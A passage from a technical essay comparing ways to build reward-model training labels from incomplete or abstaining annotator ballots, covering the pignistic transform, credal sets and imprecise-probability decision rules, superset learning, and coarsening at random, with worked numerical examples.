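Neither transform reproduces the choices people often make with Ellsberg's urn. Many prefer a bet on red to one on yellow, but prefer a bet on "yellow or white" to one on "red or white", favouring the bets whose odds they know. Under the pignistic transform, the two bets in each pair are equally good. The plausibility transform makes yellow twice as likely as red, so yellow becomes the better bet, contrary to the common first choice. Denœux adds that he knows of no argument for using the plausibility transform to make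 decisions.

### Does equal division bring back insufficient reason?

The principle of insufficient reason assigns equal probabilities to outcomes when there is no reason to favour any of them. Giang and Shenoy argue that the pignistic transform applies this principle inside every set that carries mass. They find this ironic because people adopt belief functions mainly to avoid the principle.

In the 1990 paper, Smets calls his result the "generalized insufficient reason principle" and says that earlier authors had proposed it on intuition. He claims to justify it by deriving it from requirements on bets. The derivation is valid, but the anonymity requirement already contains much of the principle. When all the mass is on "either", anonymity alone gives each order a probability of one half.

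His stronger reply is that he uses equal division only for betting. He imagines three propositions written on sheets of paper marked A, B and C. You know that exactly one is true, but not what any of them says. By symmetry, you should believe each equally. You also have no reason to believe C more or less than "A or B". No probability function can meet both conditions, but a belief function can, by giving A, B, C and "A or B" each a lower probability of zero. Smets therefore agrees that equal probabilities misrepresent ignorance. Snow (1994, online 2013) similarly argues in *Ignorance and the Expressiveness of Single- and Set-Valued Probability Models of Belief* that any single distribution ranks every pair of propositions, including pairs that a person without evidence would decline to rank.

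This reply works less well for a reward model than for a person. In Smets's theory, a person keeps the belief function and can go back to it when new evidence arrives. Developers can do the same if they store the original ballots, but a reward model trained only on the number 0.65 has no record of how much of it came from votes and how much from equal division.

Smets's work also suggests a different label. In *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities* (1994, online 2013), he considers repeated independent trials and drops any unavailable results because they carry no information. After r successes and s failures, the belief that the next trial will succeed is r/(r + s + 1), the belief that it will fail is s/(r + s + 1), and the remaining mass of 1/(r + s + 1) stays on "either outcome".

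If we treat the three unranked ballots as unavailable results, five votes for A and two for B give 0.625 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.125 for "either". The pignistic label is then about 0.69, and the reward gap is 0.79. With more votes in the same proportions, the label approaches 5/7, the value we get by leaving out unranked ballots. One can therefore accept the pignistic transform in full and still reject 0.65, because that figure counts the undecided 30% as part of what the label measures, whereas Smets's calculation treats those ballots as missing data about an underlying chance.

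### Bets made before and after an update

Critics have also questioned whether Smets's model avoids Dutch books. It does at any one moment, because pignistic prices are probabilities. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* credits Ian Hacking with pointing out in 1967 that this protection does not depend on how a person arrived at their current probabilities. But a bettor can still be vulnerable when they follow a fixed rule for changing prices and an opponent knows the rule.

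The assassin story shows how this could happen. Before any news about Peter, the bettor's pignistic price for "Mary, if Peter is innocent" is 2/3. An opponent sells the bettor a $1 ticket on Mary at that price, with a full refund if Peter is guilty. If Peter turns out to be innocent, Smets's rule sets the price of Mary at $0.50, so the opponent buys the ticket back and gains about 16.7 cents. To profit even if Peter is guilty, the opponent also sells the bettor a ticket that pays 16.7 cents if Peter is innocent. Its fair price is 12.5 cents, since the bettor gives Peter's innocence a probability of 0.75. The bettor now loses 12.5 cents either way.

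Smets argued that his transferable belief model (TBM) is safe from Dutch books even though it does not update by Bayes's rule. His annotated list, *Papers on Belief Functions and Uncertainty*, includes a 1993 paper on decisions over time whose title begins "No Dutch Book can be built against the TBM". Snow's *The Vulnerability of the Transferable Belief Model to Dutch Books* (1998) argued the opposite. In the assassin example, a bettor could avoid the loss by planning all the bets in advance under one probability distribution, but would then have to keep the price of a bet on Mary at 2/3 after Peter was cleared, which gives up the updating rule that distinguishes Smets's model from the Bayesian one.

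This dispute matters less for reward modelling than the one about insufficient reason. Developers calculate labels from a fixed set of ballots, and nobody trades against those labels between updates. If more ballots arrive, developers can recalculate the labels and train again.

### What a soft label leaves out

A more practical problem is that very different sets of ballots produce the same label. The table shows five ways 100 annotators could respond. The standard error is the usual estimate of how much the label would vary between samples of 100 people, with each ballot scored 1, 0 or 0.5.

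| Prefer A | Prefer B | Unranked | Pignistic label | Lower and upper probability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 35 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 to 0.65 | 0.048 |
| 50 | 20 | 30 | 0.65 | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.039 |
| 30 | 0 | 70 | 0.65 | 0.30 to 1.00 | 0.023 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.00 to 1.00 | 0 |

The first three rows all give a reward model the same training target, although 35 people firmly preferred B in one row and nobody did in another. The last two rows also share a target, even though one represents an evenly divided group and the other contains no preferences at all. Splitting abstentions unequally can hide them too. If a developer used a 65 to 35 split because A's model usually wins, 100 abstentions would produce the same label as 65 firm votes for A and 35 for B.

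The standard errors make the problem worse. They fall as abstentions replace votes, because every abstention scores 0.5. A developer who used them to judge which labels to trust would trust the last row most.

Cobb and Shenoy give a similar example with three outcomes. One mass function represents total ignorance, another represents knowledge that the outcomes are equally likely, and a third lies halfway between them. Both transforms give every outcome a probability of 1/3 in all three cases.

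For a single pair, storing the undecided mass u alongside the label is enough to recover the lower and upper probabilities, which are the label minus u/2 and the label plus u/2. For the ten annotators, a label of 0.65 and an undecided mass of 0.3 give the interval from 0.5 to 0.8. The standard Bradley–Terry loss does not include u, so using u requires a different training objective.

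## The case for keeping the full credal set

A label of 0.50 can come from 100 annotators who split evenly or from 100 who all left the pair unranked. The philosopher Isaac Levi, the statistician Peter Walley, and the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler argued in different ways that a person can reasonably distinguish between such cases. On their view, it is better to keep every probability the evidence allows and choose with a rule that uses the whole set.

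### Balanced evidence and missing evidence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates the difference with two coins. You know that one is fair, and about half of its last 100 tosses came up heads. You know nothing about the other. If you have to give a single probability of heads, symmetry suggests 0.5 for both. A credal set can distinguish them by assigning exactly 0.5 to the fair coin and the whole range from 0 to 1 to the other.

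*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) starts from a similar choice between two urns of 100 balls. The first holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and the second holds black and red balls in an unknown mixture. People often don't mind which colour they bet on but would rather bet on the first urn. No single probability explains this, because if black and red are equally attractive in the second urn, each must have a probability of 0.5, and the two urns should then be equally attractive. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people consider a set of probabilities for the second urn and value each bet by its lowest expected payoff across that set.

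"Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior" proves that a person ranks options by their lowest expected utility across a credal set exactly when their preferences meet certain conditions. The most distinctive condition, uncertainty aversion, requires that if two options are equally good, a lottery between them is at least as good as either. Suppose a person is indifferent between betting on black and betting on red in an urn with an unknown mixture of the two colours. Tossing a fair coin to choose the bet gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the mixture, so a cautious person can prefer the toss to either bet. Under ordinary expected utility theory, all three would be equally good. The theorem doesn't tell a developer which credal set to build from ballots.

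Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, separates imprecise probabilities, where a person has an exact degree of belief that nobody can measure exactly, from indeterminate ones, where several probabilities are equally permissible. He argues that even a person with perfect self-knowledge can have indeterminate probabilities, because an exact number based on weak evidence would be "unwarranted and arbitrary". Both readings can apply to ballots. If the three silent annotators in the ten-annotator example had hidden preferences, the interval from 0.5 to 0.8 contains one true share that we don't know, but if they had no preference, there may be no true share.

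Walley also held that beliefs should be indeterminate when there is little evidence. *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) quotes the passage where he says this, then argues the opposite. Walley interpreted the lower expectation as the most a person would pay for a bet, and the upper expectation as the least they would accept for selling it. If a ticket pays $1 when a random annotator from the ten prefers A, they would buy it at $0.50 or less, sell it at $0.80 or more, and otherwise not trade. This protects them from the Dutch book in the previous section, where the bettor lost money by selling tickets at their lower probabilities.

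An interval made from ballots reflects abstentions but not sample size. Votes of 6 to 4 and 6,000 to 4,000 both give exactly 0.60, and a 30% abstention rate gives an interval 0.3 wide however many people take part. Someone who prefers single probabilities could also store the number of votes, since a belief based on many observations should change less when new ones arrive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this reply and objects that it doesn't explain why anyone would prefer to bet on a coin known to be fair over one of unknown bias.

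Levi would also use a set of probabilities to represent disagreement within a group. The ten-annotator interval doesn't represent this disagreement, because it averages the five firm votes for A with the two for B. A set that included each annotator's opinion would run from 0 to 1 if at least one annotator firmly chose A and at least one firmly chose B.

### Rules for choosing

Once there is a set of probabilities, each option has a range of expected payoffs. For a mass function m and a payoff u, the ends of the range are

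lower expectation = Σ m(S) × (lowest u in S), upper expectation = Σ m(S) × (highest u in S),

where the sums run over all sets S that carry mass. Four rules use these ranges or the credal set behind them:

- The lower-expectation rule, also called Γ-maximin, chooses the option with the highest lower expectation.
- The Hurwicz rule chooses the option with the highest value of α × lower expectation + (1 − α) × upper expectation, where α is the weight on the worst case.
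- Maximality rejects an option if some other option has a higher expected payoff under every probability in the credal set.
- E-admissibility, Levi's rule, keeps an option only if at least one probability in the set makes it the best of all, or equal best.

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares such rules on a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70. There are six options:

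| Option | Payoff if heads | Payoff if tails | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 |

The lower-expectation rule chooses option 5, the sure payoff. Maximality rejects options 4 and 6 and leaves the other four. E-admissibility also rejects option 5, because at every probability one of the first three options is worth at least 2.40. A cautious person can therefore end up with an option that doesn't maximise expected value at any probability in their credal set. Levi avoids this by applying E-admissibility first and then using the worst case to choose among the remaining options, which leads to option 3. Option 3 also has the highest expected value at the midpoint probability of 0.49.

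### Two responses against one baseline

The pignistic, lower-expectation and Hurwicz rules all pick the same winner in a single pair. If a and b are the shares of annotators who chose A and B, A's lower and upper probabilities are a and 1 − b, and B's are b and 1 − a. A leads by a − b on both the lower and upper probabilities, so all three rules favour the response with more votes. The rules can disagree when a developer compares responses that had different numbers of abstentions.

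Suppose ten annotators compare response X with a baseline, and ten compare response Y with the same baseline. X wins 6 comparisons and loses 4, while Y wins 4, loses 1 and has 5 abstentions. The payoff is 1 if a randomly chosen annotator prefers the response to the baseline and 0 otherwise.

| Rule | Value of X | Value of Y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pignistic | 0.60 | 0.65 | Y |
| Lower expectation | 0.60 | 0.40 | X |
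| Hurwicz | 0.60 | 0.90 − 0.50α | Y if α is below 0.6 |
| Maximality | 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.90 | Neither rejected |
| E-admissibility | 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.90 | Neither rejected |

The lower-expectation rule has an even stronger effect on the rewards. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the rule's label of 0.40 gives Y a reward 0.41 below the baseline, although four of the five annotators who made a choice preferred Y. The same model fitted to the pignistic label gives Y a reward 0.62 above the baseline.

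X's advantage in the worst case comes from counting all five abstentions as possible votes for the baseline. Smets's calculation for missing results, described in the previous section, leaves the abstentions out and reserves a little mass to account for the small sample. It gives X an interval of 0.55 to 0.64 and Y an interval of 0.67 to 0.83, so Y wins under every rule in the table. People who agree on keeping the credal set can still disagree about X and Y if they build the set differently.

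### Jaffray's dominance axiom

Jean-Yves Jaffray proposed an axiom that rules out the pignistic criterion. As Denœux explains, the axiom applies when we know only which payoffs an option could have. If option P's worst payoff is at least as good as option Q's worst, and P's best is at least as good as Q's best, then P must be at least as good as Q.

Suppose P could be worth 0, 1 or 10 points and Q could be worth 0, 8 or 9. The axiom favours P, because the worst payoffs are equal and P's best is higher. The pignistic criterion averages the possible payoffs, which gives 3.67 for P and 5.67 for Q, so it favours Q.

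Jaffray justifies the axiom by constructing a situation in which P is never worse than Q:

| State of the world | Payoff of P | Payoff of Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who has no idea which state is true should clearly prefer P to Q. Jaffray assumes that preferences depend only on what we know about the payoffs, so P should also be preferable to Q whenever we know only that P's payoff is 0, 1 or 10 and Q's is 0, 8 or 9.

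Under the dominance axiom, two sets with the same worst and best payoffs are each at least as good as the other, so they are equally good. A set's value can therefore depend only on those two payoffs. The pignistic value also depends on the payoffs in between, so anyone who accepts the axiom has to reject the pignistic criterion. The dominance axiom and the usual axioms of expected utility, extended to mass functions, together lead to a general form of the Hurwicz rule, in which the weight α may vary with the worst and best payoffs.

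A defender of the pignistic criterion could reply that we should divide the probability among states rather than payoffs. If each of the four states gets probability 1/4, P is worth 5.25 and Q 4.25, as the axiom requires. Smets did ask people to settle on a list of outcomes before betting, though Denœux points out that it isn't always clear how to choose one. The axiom also oddly implies that an option worth 0 or 10 is exactly as good as one worth 0, 9 or 10.

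None of this affects the label for a single pair. With two outcomes, an undecided set contains only the worst and the best, so the pignistic criterion is the same as the Hurwicz rule with α = 0.5. Someone can accept Jaffray's axiom and still use 0.65 for the ten annotators, or choose Y over X. The conflict arises only when there are three or more outcomes that differ in value.

### Repeated strategic voting

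Surugue and Destercke argue for pessimism in a different way. In their model, voters in a plurality election see a poll and can switch their vote to try to get a winner they prefer. A switch has a gain of 1 if it produces a winner the voter likes more, −1 if it produces one they like less, and 0 otherwise. Since the poll may be slightly wrong, the voter considers a range of possible scores.

Under the pessimistic rule, a voter switches only if the lower expected gain is at least zero and the upper expected gain is positive. Unlike the lower-expectation rule, this favours the current choice. A voter who had already chosen X would keep it, because switching to Y could bring an expected loss of 0.2. A voter who had chosen Y would also keep it, because switching to X could bring an expected loss of 0.3. Under the pignistic rule, a voter switches if the average gain is positive. The other two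 rules combine the lower expected gain with either the pignistic average or the upper expected gain.

Theorem 1 covers voters who put less mass on scores further from the poll. If they use the pessimistic rule, or either combined rule with enough weight on the worst case, they eventually reach an equilibrium in which nobody wants to switch. The proof relies on the fact that every set of scores in the model includes one where switching a vote changes nothing. No set therefore offers a guaranteed gain that could make up for a possible loss in another, so a pessimistic voter switches only when it might help and cannot hurt. Reshef Meir had already proved that voting reaches an equilibrium when voters make only such moves.

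Theorem 2 shows that the Hurwicz rule needs only α > 1/2 when the sets of scores are nested around the poll. A set where the switch might help and cannot hurt contributes 1 − α to the total, and one where it might hurt and cannot help contributes −α. A set where it might do either contributes 1 − 2α, which is negative when α > 1/2. A voter then has reason to switch only if there is at least one set where the switch might help and cannot hurt.

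Proposition 1 says that convergence is not guaranteed under the pignistic rule. The proof gives an example with ten voters and four candidates, a to d, who start with 2, 2, 3 and 3 votes. Voters 8 and 2 are supposed to take turns switching until they return to the start. At each step, the voter gives equal weight to nine scores, which are the current one and the eight that differ from it by one added or missing vote. A recount of the example, with ties broken alphabetically, gives different results:

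| Switch | Scores where it helps | Scores where it hurts | Net gain | Net gain in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 8, from d to a | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Voter 2, from c to a | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Voter 8, from a to d | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Voter 2, from a to c | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The error in the first row is easy to find, because the paper lists the score (2, 3, 3, 3) both among those where the switch helps and among those where it hurts. The switch hurts there, since it changes the winner from b to a and voter 8 prefers b. The second switch is a bigger problem, because at all nine scores either a or c wins before it and a wins after it. The only change it can make is to replace voter 2's favourite, c, with their second choice, a. With other tie-breaking rules, it could help at up to two scores, but it would still hurt at two or more, so it never produces a net gain.

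The example therefore doesn't produce a cycle or prove the proposition, which could still be true. Surugue and Destercke say that similar examples exist for other ways of measuring the distance between scores, but don't print one. The two convergence theorems don't depend on the example.

Even a correct example would tell us little about reward modelling. Annotators usually label a pair once, without seeing how others voted, and have no stake in which response wins. Votes can also converge, in the sense that people stop changing them, without accurately recording what people prefer.

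Surugue and Destercke add that the pessimistic rule can be much easier to compute. The pignistic rule may require going through every completion of every ballot, and no efficient general method is known for this counting problem. This isn't an issue for a single pair, which has only two possible orders.

### Objections and replies

The lower-expectation rule can be too cautious. Suppose response V wins 2 comparisons against the baseline and loses 8, while response W wins 1, loses none and has 9 abstentions. The rule ranks V higher, by 0.2 to 0.1. A reward model trained this way would favour responses that are easy to judge, even when most people judge them to be bad. Defenders of credal sets can attribute this problem to the rule rather than the set. Maximality rejects neither response, and the Hurwicz rule chooses W unless α, the weight on the lower expectation, is above about 0.89. But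 the ballots don't determine α, and only experiments could show whether a given amount of caution makes a better reward model.

Maximality has the opposite weakness, because it may reject nothing when the intervals are wide. Over a third of the arena votes mentioned at the start had no winner. If 36% of the ballots on each of two responses were undecided, and the abstentions were unrelated, maximality would reject one of the responses only if their pignistic labels differed by more than 0.36. Collecting more ballots wouldn't narrow the intervals unless people abstained less often.

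A decision can still be possible when intervals overlap. In Troffaes's example, the expected payoff is between 1.12 and 2.80 for option 1 and between 0.93 and 2.78 for option 6. Option 1 is still better at every permitted probability, because the same coin determines both payoffs. A developer who tracks which annotators abstained on which responses may be able to make similar comparisons.

A related problem is that someone who starts with the full range from 0 to 1 can never learn, because the hypothesis can still have any probability in that range after the evidence comes in. Walley accepted this for complete ignorance but noted that a slightly narrower range works much better. With a range from 0.01 to 0.99, evidence that is 1,000 times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false raises the lower bound to 0.91.

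Credal sets can also widen when we learn something, which is called dilation. Suppose half of all users prefer response A and half write in Spanish, but nobody knows how the two groups overlap. The probability that a random user prefers A is 0.5. Once we learn whether the user writes in Spanish, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1, whichever answer we get. Critics find it strange to give up a precise probability when we know in advance that either answer will have this effect. Dilation also undermines the statistician I. J. Good's result that, for someone with precise probabilities, free information is never expected to make decisions worse.

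The usual reply is that the two intervals carry different information even though they look the same. If 80% of Spanish writers prefer A, only 20% of the others do, and the full credal set keeps this connection. The wide interval is also a reasonable description of a group whose preferences nobody has recorded. But a developer who stores only a lower and an upper probability for each group loses the connection, which makes the objection stronger.

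A final objection is that a developer must eventually choose a response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that being unable to rank two options is different from finding them equally good. If X and Y were equally good, a small improvement to X would make it the better option. Under maximality, X's share could rise from 0.60 to 0.89 without ruling out Y.

Elga argues that this freedom leads to bad sequences of choices. For example, you might be offered two bets on a coin you know nothing about. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Each has an expected payoff between −$10 and $15, so it seems permissible to refuse each one as it comes. But accepting both guarantees a profit of $5. With a single probability, at least one of the bets always has a positive expected payoff. Elga concludes that rational people need exact probabilities,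 because he thinks no reasonable rule for credal sets forbids refusing both bets.

Chandler replied in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that some decision rules do forbid refusing both bets, and Elga (2012) accepted the correction in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, defend rules that permit a person to refuse both, and point out that the stricter rule gives counterintuitive answers in other cases. Even someone using the lower-expectation rule can see that the two bets guarantee $5 if they consider them together. The practical danger for a developer is judging changes to a model one at a time. Two changes might each look risky because some annotators' preferences are unknown, yet be certain to help if made together.

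A developer could train one reward model on the lower probabilities and another on the upper ones, and choose between the rules later. Relative to the baseline, X would get a reward of 0.41 from both models, while Y would get −0.41 from the first and 2.20 from the second. This works because every comparison uses the same baseline. In an ordinary dataset of pairs, lowering the label for one response raises the label for the other, so no single set of labels can give every response its lower probability.

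## The case for using only the comparisons annotators made

The pignistic label counts each of the three ballots that don't compare A and B as half a vote for A and half for B, and the credal set widens to cover every possible vote on those ballots. On the third position, a developer chooses the rewards that make the annotators' recorded comparisons most probable and adds nothing for the missing ones.

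### Adding up the completions

The probability of an incomplete ranking is the total probability of all the complete rankings consistent with it. Under Plackett–Luce, this sum is often simple. Suppose responses 1, 2 and 3 have strengths of 14, 5 and 1, where strength is the exponential of reward. If an annotator compares only responses 1 and 2, the strength of response 3 cancels out, and the probability that response 1 wins is 14/19, or 0.74. This simplicity is one reason *Label Ranking Methods based on the Plackett-Luce Model* recommends Plackett–Luce for incomplete data over the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs it orders differently from a central ranking.

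A top-k list needs a different formula. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the probability that response 1 ranks above response 2 from the probability that responses 1 and 2 take the first two places in that order. The second probability is 14/20 × 5/6, or 0.58, because it also requires response 3 to come last. A developer therefore has to know whether a response is missing from a list because the annotator never considered it or because the annotator ranked it below the listed responses.

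When an annotator leaves a pair unranked, the completions are the two possible orders. If d is the reward gap r_A − r_B, their probabilities are σ(d) and σ(−d), which add up to 1 whatever the rewards are. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the ballot contributes nothing to the loss. For the ten annotators, that leaves

−5 log σ(d) − 2 log σ(−d),

which is lowest when σ(d) = 5/7, or 0.714, and d = 0.92. The pignistic loss instead averages the logarithms of the two probabilities, which is why it pulls the rewards together.

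This method works especially well if the ten annotators each picked a favourite from several responses, and the three who left A and B unranked picked something else. Under Plackett–Luce, the odds of choosing A over B don't depend on which other responses are available. Five choices of A and two of B therefore imply a probability of 5/7 that A beats B, however many people chose other responses. The pignistic label would move this probability closer to 1/2 merely because three annotators preferred another response.

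### Letting the model choose the completion

A different approach is to let the model fill the gaps. *Learning from Imprecise and Fuzzy Observations* (Hüllermeier, 2013) rejects training a separate model on every possible completion of the data and keeping them all. For the ten annotators, that would give four models, with labels of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Hüllermeier objects that this treats every completion as equally plausible, although a model's assumptions usually favour some over others. For example, if we know only an interval for each measurement and assume that the true values lie near a straight line, then the closer a set of values is to a line, the more plausible it is.

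His method, generalised loss minimisation, compares each prediction with the most favourable member of the recorded set:

L*(Y, ŷ) = min L(y, ŷ) over all y in Y,

where Y is the set of possible answers, ŷ is the prediction and L is the ordinary loss. Training then chooses the model and the missing answers together. Hüllermeier and Cheng (2015), in *Superset Learning Based on Generalized Loss Minimization*, call this the optimistic superset loss. Superset learning is their name for learning from sets that contain the true answer along with other candidates. The pessimistic version replaces the minimum with a maximum, so the model has to do well against the least favourable completion.

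On a single pair, the methods differ only in the loss they assign to a silent ballot:

| Method | Loss for each unranked ballot | Label for the ten annotators | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | −log σ(−\|d\|) | 0.50 | 0 |
| Pignistic | −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d) | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Sum over both orders | 0 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Optimistic | −log σ(\|d\|) | 0.80 | 1.39 |

Three ballots don't compare A with B, and optimistic fitting counts them all for A because A is already ahead. This conflicts with the fitted model, which implies that one person in five prefers B.

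The optimistic loss for an unranked ballot is highest when the two rewards are equal and falls as they move apart. If nobody ranks a pair, training therefore widens any existing gap between the rewards. The result can also depend on where training starts. With three votes for A, two for B and five unranked ballots, the best label is 0.8, but a model that starts with a higher reward for B can settle at 0.3.

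Hüllermeier and Cheng justify their method with what they call the superset assumption, that every set containing the true answer is equally likely to be recorded. They then look for the model and completion that are jointly most probable. But the same assumption supports summing over the completions, since the probability of the recorded ballots under a given model is a sum over all the completions that could have produced them. Summing gives 5/7 for the ten annotators, so the assumption alone doesn't justify 0.8.

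Optimistic fitting makes more sense when there is one right answer and the model is good at predicting it. Hüllermeier and Cheng illustrate this with unlabelled points near a boundary between two classes. The labelled points may leave little doubt about an unlabelled point's class if the boundary must be straight, but either class may be plausible if the boundary can curve. Similarly, if comparisons on many other prompts have taught a reward model that annotators dislike factual errors, it could reasonably fill in a missing comparison between a correct answer and a wrong one. It has much less basis for doing so when annotators disagree about style.

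Hüllermeier and Cheng predicted each case's ranking from the rankings of cases with similar features. They compared an optimistic method with a Plackett–Luce model that summed over completions. They scored the predictions with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for a reversed ranking. One dataset held the preferences of 5,000 people among ten types of sushi. With complete rankings, the optimistic method scored 0.323 and Plackett–Luce 0.321. After random deletion of 60% of the items, the scores were 0.296 and 0.246. The difference was smaller when the deletions removed the lowest-ranked items instead, with scores of 0.321 and 0.310.

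These results favour the optimistic method, but the two methods differ in more than how they handle missing data. The optimistic one predicts a position for each item separately and then assembles a ranking, without using Plackett–Luce. On a dataset of students' goals, it scored 0.641 against the other method's 0.386 even when no data were missing. We therefore can't tell from these experiments how much of its advantage came from choosing completions instead of summing over them.

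### When it is safe to ignore the gaps

Adding up completions can also go wrong. Couso, Dubois and Hüllermeier (2017), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Coarse Data*, distinguish two quantities that are easy to confuse. The face likelihood is the probability that the true answer lies in the recorded set. The visible likelihood is the probability that this set is recorded, which also depends on how people decide what to report.

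In one of their examples, someone rolls a die 1,000 times and reports each result as either "three or less" or "three or more". When the result is a three, a coin toss decides which report to give. Suppose 300 reports are "three or less" and 700 are "three or more". The face likelihood is highest if every roll was a three, since a three is compatible with both reports. The visible likelihood accounts for the coin toss and implies that at most 60% of the rolls were threes.

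The two likelihoods give the same estimate under a condition called coarsening at random. Coarsening is the process that turns the full ranking in an annotator's mind into the incomplete one on the ballot. It is "at random" if every ranking compatible with a ballot was equally likely to produce that ballot. The process must also provide no further information about the rewards. On a single pair, coarsening at random means people who prefer A are as likely to leave the pair unranked as people who prefer B.

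The votes of the ten annotators can't tell us whether this condition holds. The following abstention rates would all produce five votes for A, two for B and three unranked ballots:

| Abstention rate among those who prefer A | Abstention rate among those who prefer B | Share who prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.50 |
| 23% | 43% | 0.65 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.71 |
| 37.5% | 0% | 0.80 |

All four rows fit the ballots equally well, and collecting more ballots in the same proportions would not help us choose between them. Without an assumption about abstention, the visible likelihood therefore gives us the same credal set again, from 0.5 to 0.8. Leaving out the silent ballots is correct in the third row, and the pignistic label is correct in the second, where people who prefer B abstain nearly twice as often as people who prefer A. Couso and colleagues likewise explain, in general terms, that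 the pignistic transform follows from assuming that all answers compatible with a report are equally probable.

"Invent nothing for the gaps" is therefore a slightly misleading description of the third position, which invents no votes but does assume that abstention is unrelated to preference. Even when that assumption is true, the data may be useless. In an extreme case that Hüllermeier and Cheng describe, a report always adds class B when the truth is A, and class A when the truth is B. Every report then lists both classes, so no amount of data can separate them.

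### When the gaps depend on rank

With three or more responses, people may report some parts of a ranking more often than others. Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso (2017), in *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data*, study a version of this called rank-dependent coarsening. In this model, each person has a full ranking, and a random process selects some positions and reveals the order of the items there. The selection can favour certain positions, such as the top two, but it can't depend on which items occupy them.

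If the process always reveals two positions, the probability of seeing item i beat item j is

q(i, j) = Σ P(π) λ(π(i), π(j)),

where the sum runs over all rankings π that put i above j, π(i) is the position of i, and λ(r, s) is the chance of revealing positions r and s. The paper's example uses the strengths from earlier, 14, 5 and 1, and always reveals the top two positions:

| Pair | True win rate of the stronger item | Win rate among revealed pairs | True reward gap | Gap fitted to revealed pairs |
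|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 1.03 | 0.92 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 1.61 | 0.24 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 2.64 | 1.15 |

Item 3 appears in the data only when it reaches the top two, so we mostly see it when it ranked unusually well. Its losses to item 1 often go unrecorded because item 2 took the other top-two place.

Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues say that the revealed win rates no longer fit a Plackett–Luce model. The rates do fit one exactly, but with different strengths from the original ones, since the last column adds up (0.92 + 0.24 is 1.15 after rounding). If θ is an item's strength and S is the sum of all the strengths, the odds that i beats j among top-two pairs are (S − θ_j)/(S − θ_i). This is a Bradley–Terry model with strengths 1/(S − θ). A developer could therefore find that the model fits the data perfectly and still have the wrong gaps.

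The distortion can be severe when there are many items. Suppose one response has a 20% chance of coming first and another has a 10% chance. The true reward gap between them is 0.69, but the top-two data give a gap of only 0.12.

Other kinds of incomplete ballot cause no distortion under Plackett–Luce. If each annotator picks one favourite and the developer records it as beating every other response, the odds for each pair are correct. They are also correct if annotators reveal only the order of the bottom two. The top-two error arises because the developer treats those responses as if someone had chosen the pair in advance. It disappears if the developer records that they came first and second among all the responses shown, and uses the top-k formula.

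### What the simulations and theorems found

The gaps are wrong in the example, but the order of the items is right. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues tested how well common ranking methods recover the order when they ignore the coarsening process. They simulated Plackett–Luce rankings of three, four, five and seven items, revealed one pair of positions at a time, and averaged each result over 500 runs. For comparison, they gave each method all the pairs from every ranking.

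Revealing only one pair made learning harder, especially when the two positions were next to each other. All the methods still did fairly well, with Bradley–Terry slightly better than the others. The feedback arc set method, which chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest recorded comparisons, was the weakest. Weighting every pair equally, regardless of how often it appeared, did not improve Bradley–Terry.

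Bradley–Terry did noticeably worse when the rankings came from a Mallows model, so it had done well in the first set of simulations partly because the data matched its assumptions. Copeland's rule did much better than every other method on the Mallows rankings. It ranks items by how many opponents they beat in a majority of comparisons and ignores the size of the majority.

The team also used the sushi data, taking one comparison from each of the 5,000 people. One test always used the same two positions in each person's ranking, and another used random positions. Nobody knows the true collective ranking, so the team compared each method's result with the one it produced from all the pairs. Over 100 repetitions, the methods performed about equally well, and random positions gave better results than fixed ones. Because each method was compared only with its own result, this measures how much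 information the coarsening removed, not which method was closest to the truth.

For Plackett–Luce rankings, the team proved that coarsening to pairs of positions never reverses a majority. They matched each ranking that puts the stronger item above the weaker one with the ranking that swaps the two. Both rankings place the items in the same pair of positions, so they are equally likely to reveal the comparison. The ranking with the stronger item higher is more probable under Plackett–Luce, so the stronger item wins more of the revealed comparisons.

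Copeland's rule and the feedback arc set method are therefore consistent: their chance of finding the correct order approaches 1 as the data grow. They can be inconsistent for other distributions. Suppose 80% of people rank item 1 first, 10% rank the items 2–3–1, and 10% rank them 3–2–1. If the process reveals only the bottom two positions, item 1 appears only when it comes last, so it loses every recorded comparison.

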